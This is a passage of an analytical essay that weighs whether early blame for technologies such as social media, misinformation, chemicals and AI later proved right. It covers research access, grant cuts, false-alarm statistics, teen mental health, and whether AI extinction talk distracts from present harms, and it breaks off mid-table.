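Researchers who study a platform from outside usually collect posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software request data from another's. Weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, announced new limits on its APIs in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* (2018). An app now needed Facebook's approval to read the posts and comments on any page, or to see which pages its own users had liked. Apps could no longer ask users for their political views or the news they had read, even with their consent.

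These limits went well beyond the method Aleksandr Kogan had used. His app collected data about its users' friends, which Facebook had stopped most apps from doing by 2015. Pages, by contrast, belong to politicians, newspapers and campaign groups, who post on them to be read.

The media scholar Axel Bruns objected to Facebook's limits on data access within weeks, in an article titled *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted* (2018). A year later, in *After the 'APIcalypse'*, he wrote that the limits had particularly damaged research on abuse, hate speech, trolling and disinformation. In *Some Provocations to Social Media Researchers after the Cambridge Analytica Moment* (2019), his notes on a talk by Rebekah Tromble, he recorded that Facebook was by then refusing most applications for access.

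The limits also made the claims about 2016 harder to test. Eady and colleagues could study Russian posts on Twitter because Twitter let outsiders collect the posts that volunteers' feeds were drawn from. A similar study of Facebook, where the Russian posts reached many more people, would need a list of the pages each volunteer had liked and the posts on those pages. After April 2018, researchers could get neither through an app without Facebook's approval. Meta now decides who may investigate whether it swayed an election, as people suspect. It worked with academics on the 2020 experiments, but it could have refused, and it took part in setting the questions.

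Facebook has used the FTC settlement in the same way. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University recruited volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads Facebook showed them. In August 2021 Facebook closed the researchers' accounts and suggested that the settlement required it to. Samuel Levine, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that this was inaccurate because the settlement leaves room for good-faith research. He hoped that Facebook was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other aims". The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that Facebook had acted hours after Edelson told it that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. But Facebook had been telling them to stop since October 2020.

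The closure of data access comes closer to distortion than any other change after 2016. People believed a claim about Cambridge Analytica that went beyond the evidence, companies changed their rules in its name, and independent research on online abuse and propaganda lost out. The second test, whether the blame caused the change, is harder to meet. The historian Frédéric Clavert (2024) calls the scandal an excuse, because Facebook had begun restricting access for commercial reasons in 2015, as had LinkedIn. Bruns now agrees, and in *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse* (2026) he calls it a "convenient excuse" for many platforms. If they are right, Facebook would have closed much of this access anyway, and the scandal only let it do so faster and with less resistance.

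Later cuts to researchers' access had other causes. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, after Elon Musk bought it, and Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in August 2024. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms. The act, itself a response to the worry about elections, may restore some of the access that researchers lost through an earlier response to it.

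### A new research field

In *False memories to fake news*, Ruiz Iglesias, Benett and colleagues (2026) found that the number of academic papers with the word "misinformation" in their title, abstract or other catalogue information rose from 118 in 2011 to 3,380 in 2023. They date the start of the surge to 2016. Many of these papers use the word only in passing. In *Disinformation*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2022) counted 5,666 papers from 2002 to 2021 under a wider set of terms and found that the surge in most leading countries came after 2019, which points to the pandemic.

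*What do we study when we study misinformation?* makes it possible to separate the two causes. It covers 759 experimental studies in which researchers showed people false claims about the real world and measured their responses. Some dealt with more than one topic.

| Year | All studies | On politics | On Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2017 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| 2018 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
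| 2019 | 66 | 35 | 0 |
| 2020 | 175 | 84 | 29 |
| 2021 | 312 | 110 | 111 |

The rise from 3 studies to 66 happened before the pandemic and is probably due in large part to 2016. Covid-19 drove much of the later growth. Researchers clearly moved into the field, but nobody seems to have added up their grants, so the amount of funding is unclear.

Misinformation research grew out of a claim about votes, but it has produced little evidence about what people do. Only 12 of the 759 studies measured behaviour. Eleven of those measured online behaviour, such as sharing an article, and the other timed how fast people tapped keys. None measured voting or vaccination. Fewer than 7% of all the studies left any time between showing people a false claim and measuring its effect, and 78% used participants from the United States or Europe. Nine used deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic audio, images or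 video of a real person. Some of these limits are unavoidable, since researchers can't watch people vote and have good reason not to expose them to false claims about vaccines.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues complain instead that the field rarely asks why platforms work as they do. They trace this to the research of the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who had shown since the 1970s that leading questions can change what people remember. Her work became prominent during the "Satanic panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, when American courts convicted daycare workers and others of ritual child abuse that had never happened. Loftus was a leading sceptic of the therapies that "recovered" memories of such abuse. In her experiments, somebody hears a false statement and then believes it. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think that research after 2016 applied the same structure to social media, and so concentrates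 on false statements and the people who believe them, and pays little attention to the engineers and managers who designed the feeds.

They also criticise the common shortcut of counting a post as misinformation if it links to an unreliable website. Professional propagandists avoid outright lies where they can. In the Second World War, the Allied command advised its own propagandists to "never tell a lie which can be discovered". A method that looks for fabrications will miss most of what propagandists produce.

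These gaps are real, but they aren't evidence that research on misinformation crowded out work on platform design. Other scholars study the design of social media, as the same paper acknowledges, and nobody has shown that their work shrank as misinformation research grew. Facebook's decision to close its data could have contributed as much to the neglect of platform design as the researchers' own habits did.

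### The cuts of 2025

American conservatives came to blame the researchers. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order against federal censorship, and in April the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university research, began cancelling grants. Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the first wave at about 430 grants worth $328 million. By mid-May the NSF had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $1 billion, according to Myers's *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (2025). Most of these grants concerned diversity, but scores dealt with online content. The National Institutes of Health cancelled at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, including some on how these undermine treatment for cancer and HIV.

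Officials argued that such research had led platforms to censor conservatives. Myers found no evidence that any of the studies had done so, and none of the grant summaries that the *New York Times* reviewed called for censoring anything. The complaint had some basis elsewhere. During the 2020 election, a group of researchers led by Stanford and the University of Washington reported posts to the platforms, which labelled, removed or restricted about a third of them. Biden administration officials also pressed Facebook over posts about Covid-19. But the platforms decided what to take down, and the cuts fell on people who had only studied the subject, which the first section would class as an error about the actor.

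The effect of the blame on funding is easier to show here than in any earlier episode because the National Science Foundation (NSF) explained its decision. Its director announced that it would no longer support research with the goal of combating misinformation that could be used to infringe on Americans' free speech. The Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant for a tool to detect videos and photos fabricated with AI. The Federal Bureau of Investigation closed its unit that tracked foreign influence operations, so the government gave up some of its capacity to find covert campaigns. That capacity had been among the better results of 2016.

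Even if fear of misinformation was exaggerated from the start, the cuts were a poor correction. They ended projects on covert campaigns and fabricated video, whereas a correction would have started with the weakest work, such as yet another survey of whether people believe a headline. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost his grant for research on ways to get around censorship in China. He suspects that officials saw the word "censorship" and assumed he wanted to censor them.

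## How often has early blame for a technology turned out to be right?

Nobody has worked out what share of early warnings about new technologies later evidence supported. Comic books, video games and Russian posts became famous cases partly because the blame placed on them was doubtful. Studying only cases like these would suggest that early alarms are usually wrong, while studying only asbestos and cigarettes would suggest the opposite. Researchers have come closest to an answer in environmental health, where they have collected both missed warnings and supposed false alarms.

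### Eighty-eight supposed false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies of missed warnings. One was asbestos, which has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by breathing in its fibres. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the editors also asked industry representatives for cases in which precautions had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable example. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* lists two possible examples for later study, the dumping of sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium bug.

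Cases that editors chose because they were missed warnings cannot show how common missed warnings are. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) instead collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from four works.

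A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization were the preferred evidence, followed by national reviews and then journal articles. The second volume of *Late lessons* published the full list in 2013, and the totals for each verdict are below.

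| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm raised, but no regulator acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could raise another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were the warning label on saccharin, the American refusal to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, which it never did on a large scale. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precaution.

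Four in 88 is about 5%, but that is not the rate at which alarms turn out to be false. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the criteria counted many highly uncertain risks as real. For instance, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as causes. The list classifies Love Canal as a real risk with more confidence than follow-up studies of its residents support.

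The list also doesn't show when people misjudged the extent of a harm. It counts acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. But the American government's research programme found no known damage to most forests, so anyone who had expected damage everywhere was largely wrong. The list also excludes the MMR scare from its false alarms because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even though British parents who refused it were acting on a false alarm.

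These choices change the result a lot, even with the 13 cases about trade-offs and multiple risks set aside. Among the cases with a firm verdict, 4 of 32 alarms were false, or one in eight. If every alarm that regulators ignored was also false, the figure rises to 15 of 43, about one in three. If the unsettled ones were false too, it rises to 47 of 75, nearly two in three. Both higher figures are surely too high, since the ignored alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. Even so, the figure depends too heavily on the definitions to be much use as a base rate.

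The 88 alarms are also an unusual sample because they include only those that somebody later disputed. They leave out warnings that proved so clearly right that nobody disputed them, and alarms so clearly wrong that everyone forgot them. Nobody knows which omitted group is larger.

### Chemicals and media

There is another reason not to apply the figures to social media. Hansen and Tickner's list includes mobile phones and computer screens, but the worry about them was mostly radiation, not what people saw or did with them.

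A chemical stays the same from one study to the next, and researchers can measure the dose, give it to animals and look for a disease with few other causes, such as mesothelioma. An app's effect on depression is harder to study because depression has many causes, teenagers choose how much they use the app, and the app keeps changing. In a University of Cambridge account of his *Science* article with Orben, J. Nathan Matias says that products change daily or weekly and adapt to each user, so research can be out of date before it is published.

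Warnings about media are seldom shown to be right or wrong. Orben's history of them includes Greek philosophers' worries about writing and an eighteenth-century fear of "reading mania". None of these was confirmed as a serious harm, as asbestos was, which is a reason to start out somewhat doubtful about a new warning of this kind. It is a fairly weak reason, because most of the earlier questions went unanswered.

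### How leaded petrol survived its warning

In October 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died, some after hallucinating. The refinery was making tetraethyl lead, a fuel additive that stops engines from knocking. At a government conference the next year, the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. An official committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban. It urged the government to keep studying the question, but the government left the research to industry.

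For the next four decades, most of the evidence came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by the industry. He argued that lead was naturally present in the body, that there was a safe level, and that critics had to demonstrate actual harm before anyone should change the fuel. Critics lacked the money and data to do so. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

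The claim that "the evidence is not in" was true in 1925. It became a reason for fifty years of delay because the people asking for proof also controlled the research that could supply it. Hansen and Tickner describe a later form of the tactic, in which companies recruited reputable scientists in advance to dispute any hazard linked to their products, whether or not it was real. They suspect this is one reason so many real risks ended up on lists of false alarms.

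Orben and Matias describe a similar pattern in technology. Companies put little money into safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack data and funds. Good causal evidence therefore arrives late, governments hesitate to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. According to Matias, some executives have allegedly refused to fund safety work without causal evidence, while also declining to fund the research needed to produce it.

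In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned doctors against playing down television's effects just because statistically sound research was missing. Orben notes that people who doubt a panic are often told that the harm will show up only after more time has passed. That prediction can't be disproved if its supporters can always ask for more time.

### Teenagers and social media

The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt blame smartphones and social media for a decline in teenagers' mental health. In a federal survey, the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 8% in 2010 to nearly 16% in 2019, and girls fared worse than boys. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that childhood moved onto phones between 2010 and 2015, and that teenagers lost sleep, attention and time with friends as a result. He points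 out that teenagers' mental health declined similarly in other English-speaking countries and Nordic countries at about the same time.

In a review of the book for *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that the timing is only a correlation, and that in studies following teenagers over time, those already struggling tend to use the platforms more. She also feared that blaming screens would distract people from the real causes, such as poverty, violence and discrimination. So far, no one has shown that any budget or programme has shrunk as a result.

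#### How strong is the link?

For social media to explain the whole doubling, removing it would have to halve the rate, which is an attributable fraction of 0.5. This requires p(RR − 1) = 1, where p is the share of teenagers who are heavy users and RR is their risk relative to everyone else's. If half of teenagers are heavy users, their risk has to be three times that of the others. With an overall rate of 16%, that means 8% among light users and 24% among heavy users, a correlation of about 0.22.

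In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. This is a correlation of about 0.06, roughly the same as the long-term link between violent games and aggression and far below the 0.22 that the full claim needs. But they measured technology in general, including television. Haidt and Twenge say the correlation for girls and social media alone is around 0.15 to 0.2. That is close to what the full claim needs, provided that social media use causes the whole correlation and none of it comes from unhappy girls turning to their phones.

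Experiments can separate the effects of a platform from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. Economists led by Hunt Allcott paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections, and their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In the 2020 Meta experiment that tested people's politics, six weeks without Facebook also improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. With an effect of 0.06, about 52 of every 100 people who left would feel better than the typical person who stayed.

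These effects are real but small, and nobody in the 2020 experiment was under 18. Haidt's main objection is that such experiments cannot work in principle. He argues that a girl who quits Instagram alone still has friends who spend their evenings on it, so she may feel more left out than before, and that the benefit would come only if everybody quit together.

Some evidence supports this idea. Facebook opened in 2004 and reached American colleges one group at a time, so economists could compare whole campuses with and without it. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, including any effect on students who never joined. That is much smaller than the effect needed to double depression, though Facebook in 2004 had no news feed and did not run on phones.

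#### Australia's experiment

Australia has come closest to testing what happens when everybody leaves social media together. Since 10 December 2025, Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X, YouTube and several other platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The law does not punish children or parents.

The law's first results are mostly about enforcement. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares a survey from just before the law with one from three months after. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Half of those who still had one said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being. The regulator is evaluating a policy that it also enforces, but Stanford's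 Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

Children also use the platforms without accounts. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 81.5% of 803 children surveyed had used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents and similarly found that over 85% of those under 16 were still on the platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Some used fake accounts or borrowed a friend's.

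The flat well-being figures don't count against Haidt. Even if having an account doubled a child's risk of depression, and one child in ten without an account were depressed, the rate among all children would have fallen only from 15.2% to 14.2%. A survey of 803 children cannot reliably detect a change of one percentage point.

The two side effects were that the share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, and that children used messaging apps and online games more often. But the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%. If Haidt is right that children feel pressure to use social media because everyone else does, this drop may be the more important early sign.

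The government responded with tougher enforcement. In June 2026 it announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million, by which time platforms had removed more than 5 million accounts (AdNews, *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban*, 2026). In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced legal action against five platforms, according to The News International's *Australia to sue 5 tech giants* (2026). In November Australia's highest court heard challenges to the law (McGuirk, *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Turkey have moved towards similar laws without waiting for Australia's results.

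#### The American juries

In the United States, juries held social media companies responsible for harm before regulators did. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, a day after a verdict in New Mexico that campaigners also welcomed (Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026)). The plaintiff, now a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms. The jury awarded $6 million and blamed designs that kept users hooked, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Such lawsuits blame design rather than other users' posts to try to get around Section 230. A judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies appealed.

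A civil jury decides whether it is more likely than not that a company harmed one person. Its verdict can be right even if social media explains very little of the rise in teenage depression, because a small average effect is compatible with severe harm to a few teenagers. Lawyers also choose which plaintiffs go first. The verdict is therefore almost no evidence of the attributable fraction, the share of teenage depression that social media causes.

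The lawsuits may contribute more evidence by forcing companies to hand over documents. In 2021 a former employee leaked Facebook research in which about a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on the other eleven problems in the research, more struggling girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 describe a 2020 Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The plaintiffs say Meta buried the result. Meta says the method was flawed, and a week without Facebook is indeed a weak test, since people asked to give it up can guess what the researchers expect.

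#### What would settle it

Australia's law can test Haidt's claim only if children there spend much less time on social media. If use among under-16s fell by half and stayed down, the claim would predict a large drop in depression and self-harm within a few years. The drop would have to be larger than any among Australians a few years older or among children of the same age in countries without such a law. It would also have to reverse a good part of the increase since 2010. A drop of a few per cent would mean that social media did some harm, but less than Haidt claimed.

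Finding no difference after a real fall in use would be strong evidence against him. Supporters could still reply that children had swapped TikTok for games and group chats, or that the damage takes longer to heal. That reply would be more convincing if they said now how many years they need. The regulator has scheduled surveys for late 2026 and late 2027 and will draw on phone-tracking data and government records. An independent review must take place within two years of the law's start.

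Research might also point to a different remedy. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start using social media may matter as much as restricting access.

### What false alarms and missed warnings cost

The swine flu programme of 1976 is the best-documented false alarm on the list. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu never came back, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before the government stopped. By then doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was several times more common among vaccinated people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and settling them probably cost about as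 much as the federal government had spent on the programme.

That is a serious loss, but it is far smaller than the harm asbestos caused. Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms generally do less damage than missed warnings, because their costs are mostly economic and regulators can notice and reverse them fairly quickly, while the harm from a missed warning continues for decades. In *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette makes a related distinction between pure science, where a false alarm is the worse mistake, and science that affects people's welfare, where a missed warning is worse.

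Their argument is weaker for false alarms that stop something useful. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation for most of two decades, and one estimate put the cost of food-borne disease in the United States at up to $5.3 billion a year. Irradiation would have prevented only part of that. No one can identify the people who fell ill because of the delay, so the mistake was easy to tolerate. A social media ban could do similar hidden harm, for example to a lonely teenager whose only friends are online. Some Australian children have already told the regulator that they find it harder to communicate and feel less connected.

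It would help if warnings that proved right had looked different at the time from those that proved wrong. The usual candidates for distinguishing features are a dose-response relationship (more exposure brings more harm), an explanation of how the technology causes the harm, and supporting evidence from the company itself.

| Warning | More exposure, more harm? | Mechanism | Company evidence | Outcome |
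|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Yes, in people, by 1950 | Partly understood | Damning, but secret until the 1990s | Missed warning |
| Leaded petrol | Yes, in workers | Lead was a known poison | Industry ran most of the research | Missed warning |
| Saccharin | In rats | Found in rats, later judged irrelevant to people | None known | False alarm |
| Swine flu, 1976 | No | Fitted three theories of flu cycles | Does not apply | False alarm |
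| Teenagers and social media | Weak, cause disputed | Several proposed | Leaks and court filings, disputed | Open |

A plausible mechanism is the least useful evidence for separating correct early blame from false alarms, because the false alarms had one too, as did Wertham's theory that children imitate comic-book villains. Companies' internal evidence is much more useful, but people outside the cigarette companies didn't see it until decades after it was needed. In these few cases, the best evidence is a dose-response relationship in people, at doses they really encounter. Social media has a weak version of this relationship, and it is weakest in experiments, which identify causes most clearly.

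Hansen and Tickner think it was virtually impossible to know in 1977 that saccharin's effect on rats would not carry over to people, or in 1976 that swine flu would not return. They are probably right about saccharin, but there was early evidence that swine flu might be mild. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the idea.

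## Does attention to one risk take attention from another?

The 1976 swine flu programme did measurable damage in injuries, lawsuits and money. Critics of technology panics think such panics do further harm by leading a society to neglect a worse danger while it attends to the wrong one. Thierer argues that "if everything is viewed as a risk, then nothing is a risk". He quotes Sunstein's claim that "individuals and societies may be fearful of nonexistent dangers or trivial risks" while neglecting real ones. Thierer supports his view with argument and this citation, but he does not measure any diversion of attention.

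In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Grady and Castro made the same claim about AI, writing that exaggerated fears "have crowded out reasonable discussion". One of their historical examples weakens that claim. The composer John Philip Sousa complained that recorded music would ruin singing and discourage the study of music, and they think this distracted from his better complaint, that record makers copied composers' work without paying. But Congress gave composers a right to payment for such copies in 1909, when the complaints were still recent.

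One risk crowds out another only if both draw on the same limited supply and that supply does not grow to meet demand. People's worry, legislative time, grant money and trained specialists are separate supplies, so a scare could use up one without affecting the others.

### Worry during the pandemic

The psychologist Elke Weber used the phrase "finite pool of worry" in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. If people can only worry so much, a new threat should make them worry less about old ones. The 2008 recession seemed to support this idea, because doubts about climate change grew as the economy shrank. Covid-19 provided a better test, since an enormous new threat arrived within weeks.

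Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, during lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the respondent's own family, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid-19. Over the same period, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half.

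In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. They suggest that attention may be the limited resource.

The loss of attention could be steep. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, looked at every link that American Facebook users shared. The share of links that were climate stories fell 80%, from 0.25% on a typical day before late March 2020 to 0.05% afterwards. The number of climate links also dropped, so the smaller share was not just due to more posts about the virus. Sharing of climate links recovered for a while that autumn, when wildfires were burning in the West.

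Some evidence suggests that people can only worry about so much at once. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million climate tweets and found less fear and anxiety in them when Covid-19 surged, although the effect weakened in 2021 and 2022. But the most anxious people may have been tweeting about the virus instead. Surveys that question the same people repeatedly are better evidence about worry, even if some respondents exaggerate their concern to look good.

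If this carries over to technology panics, parents who read about online predators in 2006 probably cared as much about bullying at school as they had before. They may have talked about it less, and politicians are more likely to notice what people talk about.

### Legislators' time

A parliament can study many problems at once by dividing them among committees, but its leaders and the full chamber can settle only a few at a time. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2004) argue that this bottleneck is why American policy on most subjects changes in small steps for years, then changes sharply when leaders take the subject up.

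*Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, by Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, compared what governments in the United States and several European countries attended to after the Second World War. When the economy, defence, foreign affairs and the running of government itself took up more of the agenda, governments attended to a narrower range of other subjects. A technology panic therefore competes for whatever attention these core subjects leave, and a recession or a war probably pushes out more than any panic does.

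It is less clear where the displaced attention goes. In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Policy & Politics, 2024), the political scientist Jonathan Lewallen asks whether attention might shift to other issues when Congress concentrates its final decisions on one set of disputes. For example, members who can't get a vote on their subject could hold hearings on it instead.

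Popular symbolic measures also take little legislative time. The House passed the 2006 bill against social networks in schools and libraries almost unanimously, so it cannot have taken much time from other bills. It could still have done harm by making members feel that they had dealt with child safety, but the cause would then be complacency rather than a shortage of time.

### Money and specialists

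The trade-off is most direct in budgets, because an agency with a fixed sum can't spend the same dollar on two subjects. But that doesn't show which subject loses money. Extra money for video game research could come from gun research, dental research, or a new grant from Congress. In the 2013 firearm research agenda, video games were the topic of only one question.

Funding does not always follow academic attention. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) compares research on reducing bias in algorithms with research on the more speculative question of whether robots could have rights. The two fields published at similar rates, but the work on bias received roughly three times as many grants per publication and more than seven times as many mentions in policy documents. The comparison cannot show what either field would have received if the other had not existed.

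Specialist staff are harder to increase than money, at least in the short run. A government can double its budget for testing whether AI helps people make biological weapons, but it cannot quickly double the number of people who know how to run the tests. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, only 28 dealt mainly with biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive scheming by AI systems, or methods for controlling them. Companies and institutes publish some of this work as reports, so there are more experts than the paper count suggests. The pool is probably still small enough that moving ten people would matter more than moving a few million dollars.

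### Extinction against present harms

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from biased algorithms, invasions of privacy and misinformation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords later agreed that such fears must not distract policymakers, though the committee would not rule out catastrophe.

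*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, helping companies steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

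Swoboda and colleagues find little support for any of the argument's steps. Investment in generative AI did soar in 2023, but the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down. Politicians also kept dealing with present harms. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

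Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so he has a stake in the answer. A more serious weakness is that examples of continued activity cannot show how much more activity there would have been without the talk of extinction.

The dispute over motives is also inconclusive. An opinion piece in Undark suggests that people who build AI give up less by warning of a hypothetical threat than by dealing with present harms. But Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, was among those who said that current problems deserved full attention, so a large AI company evidently saw some use in the distraction argument too.

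The reverse argument is that attention to present harms crowds out attention to catastrophic ones. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre on existential risk, asks why people should not care about both. He objects that *Nature*'s editors dismissed the larger risk without considering how to manage it. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence people should need before looking into it.

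Newsom's veto fits this reverse argument, since he complained that the bill overlooked smaller models that might be just as disruptive. He also cited the burden on California's companies, so concern for present harms probably didn't decide the veto.

In Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers, the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and their number grew from 318 to 1,213. Ethics therefore does not seem to have lost researchers to safety, though its share at the machine learning and language conferences had slipped to 4.2% by 2025.

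The two researchers worry more about the separation between safety and ethics research than about shrinking attention. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. Part of this gap comes from the researchers' definitions, which usually place research on social bias under ethics. To test for this, they checked the vocabulary separately and found that only three of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

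They also point out that most companies' frameworks for dangerous AI set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not for discrimination. Companies may still work on discrimination. According to *Brainrot* (2026), they tend to work on risks that the law covers, that affect their profits and that are easy to identify, and these criteria favour work on hate speech and discrimination. The paper focuses on the risk that AI could erode people's skills and become addictive, which neither side of the 2023 quarrel discussed much.

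### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three experiments during 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe, another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

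Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so the last column shows p-values adjusted for this. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

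| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
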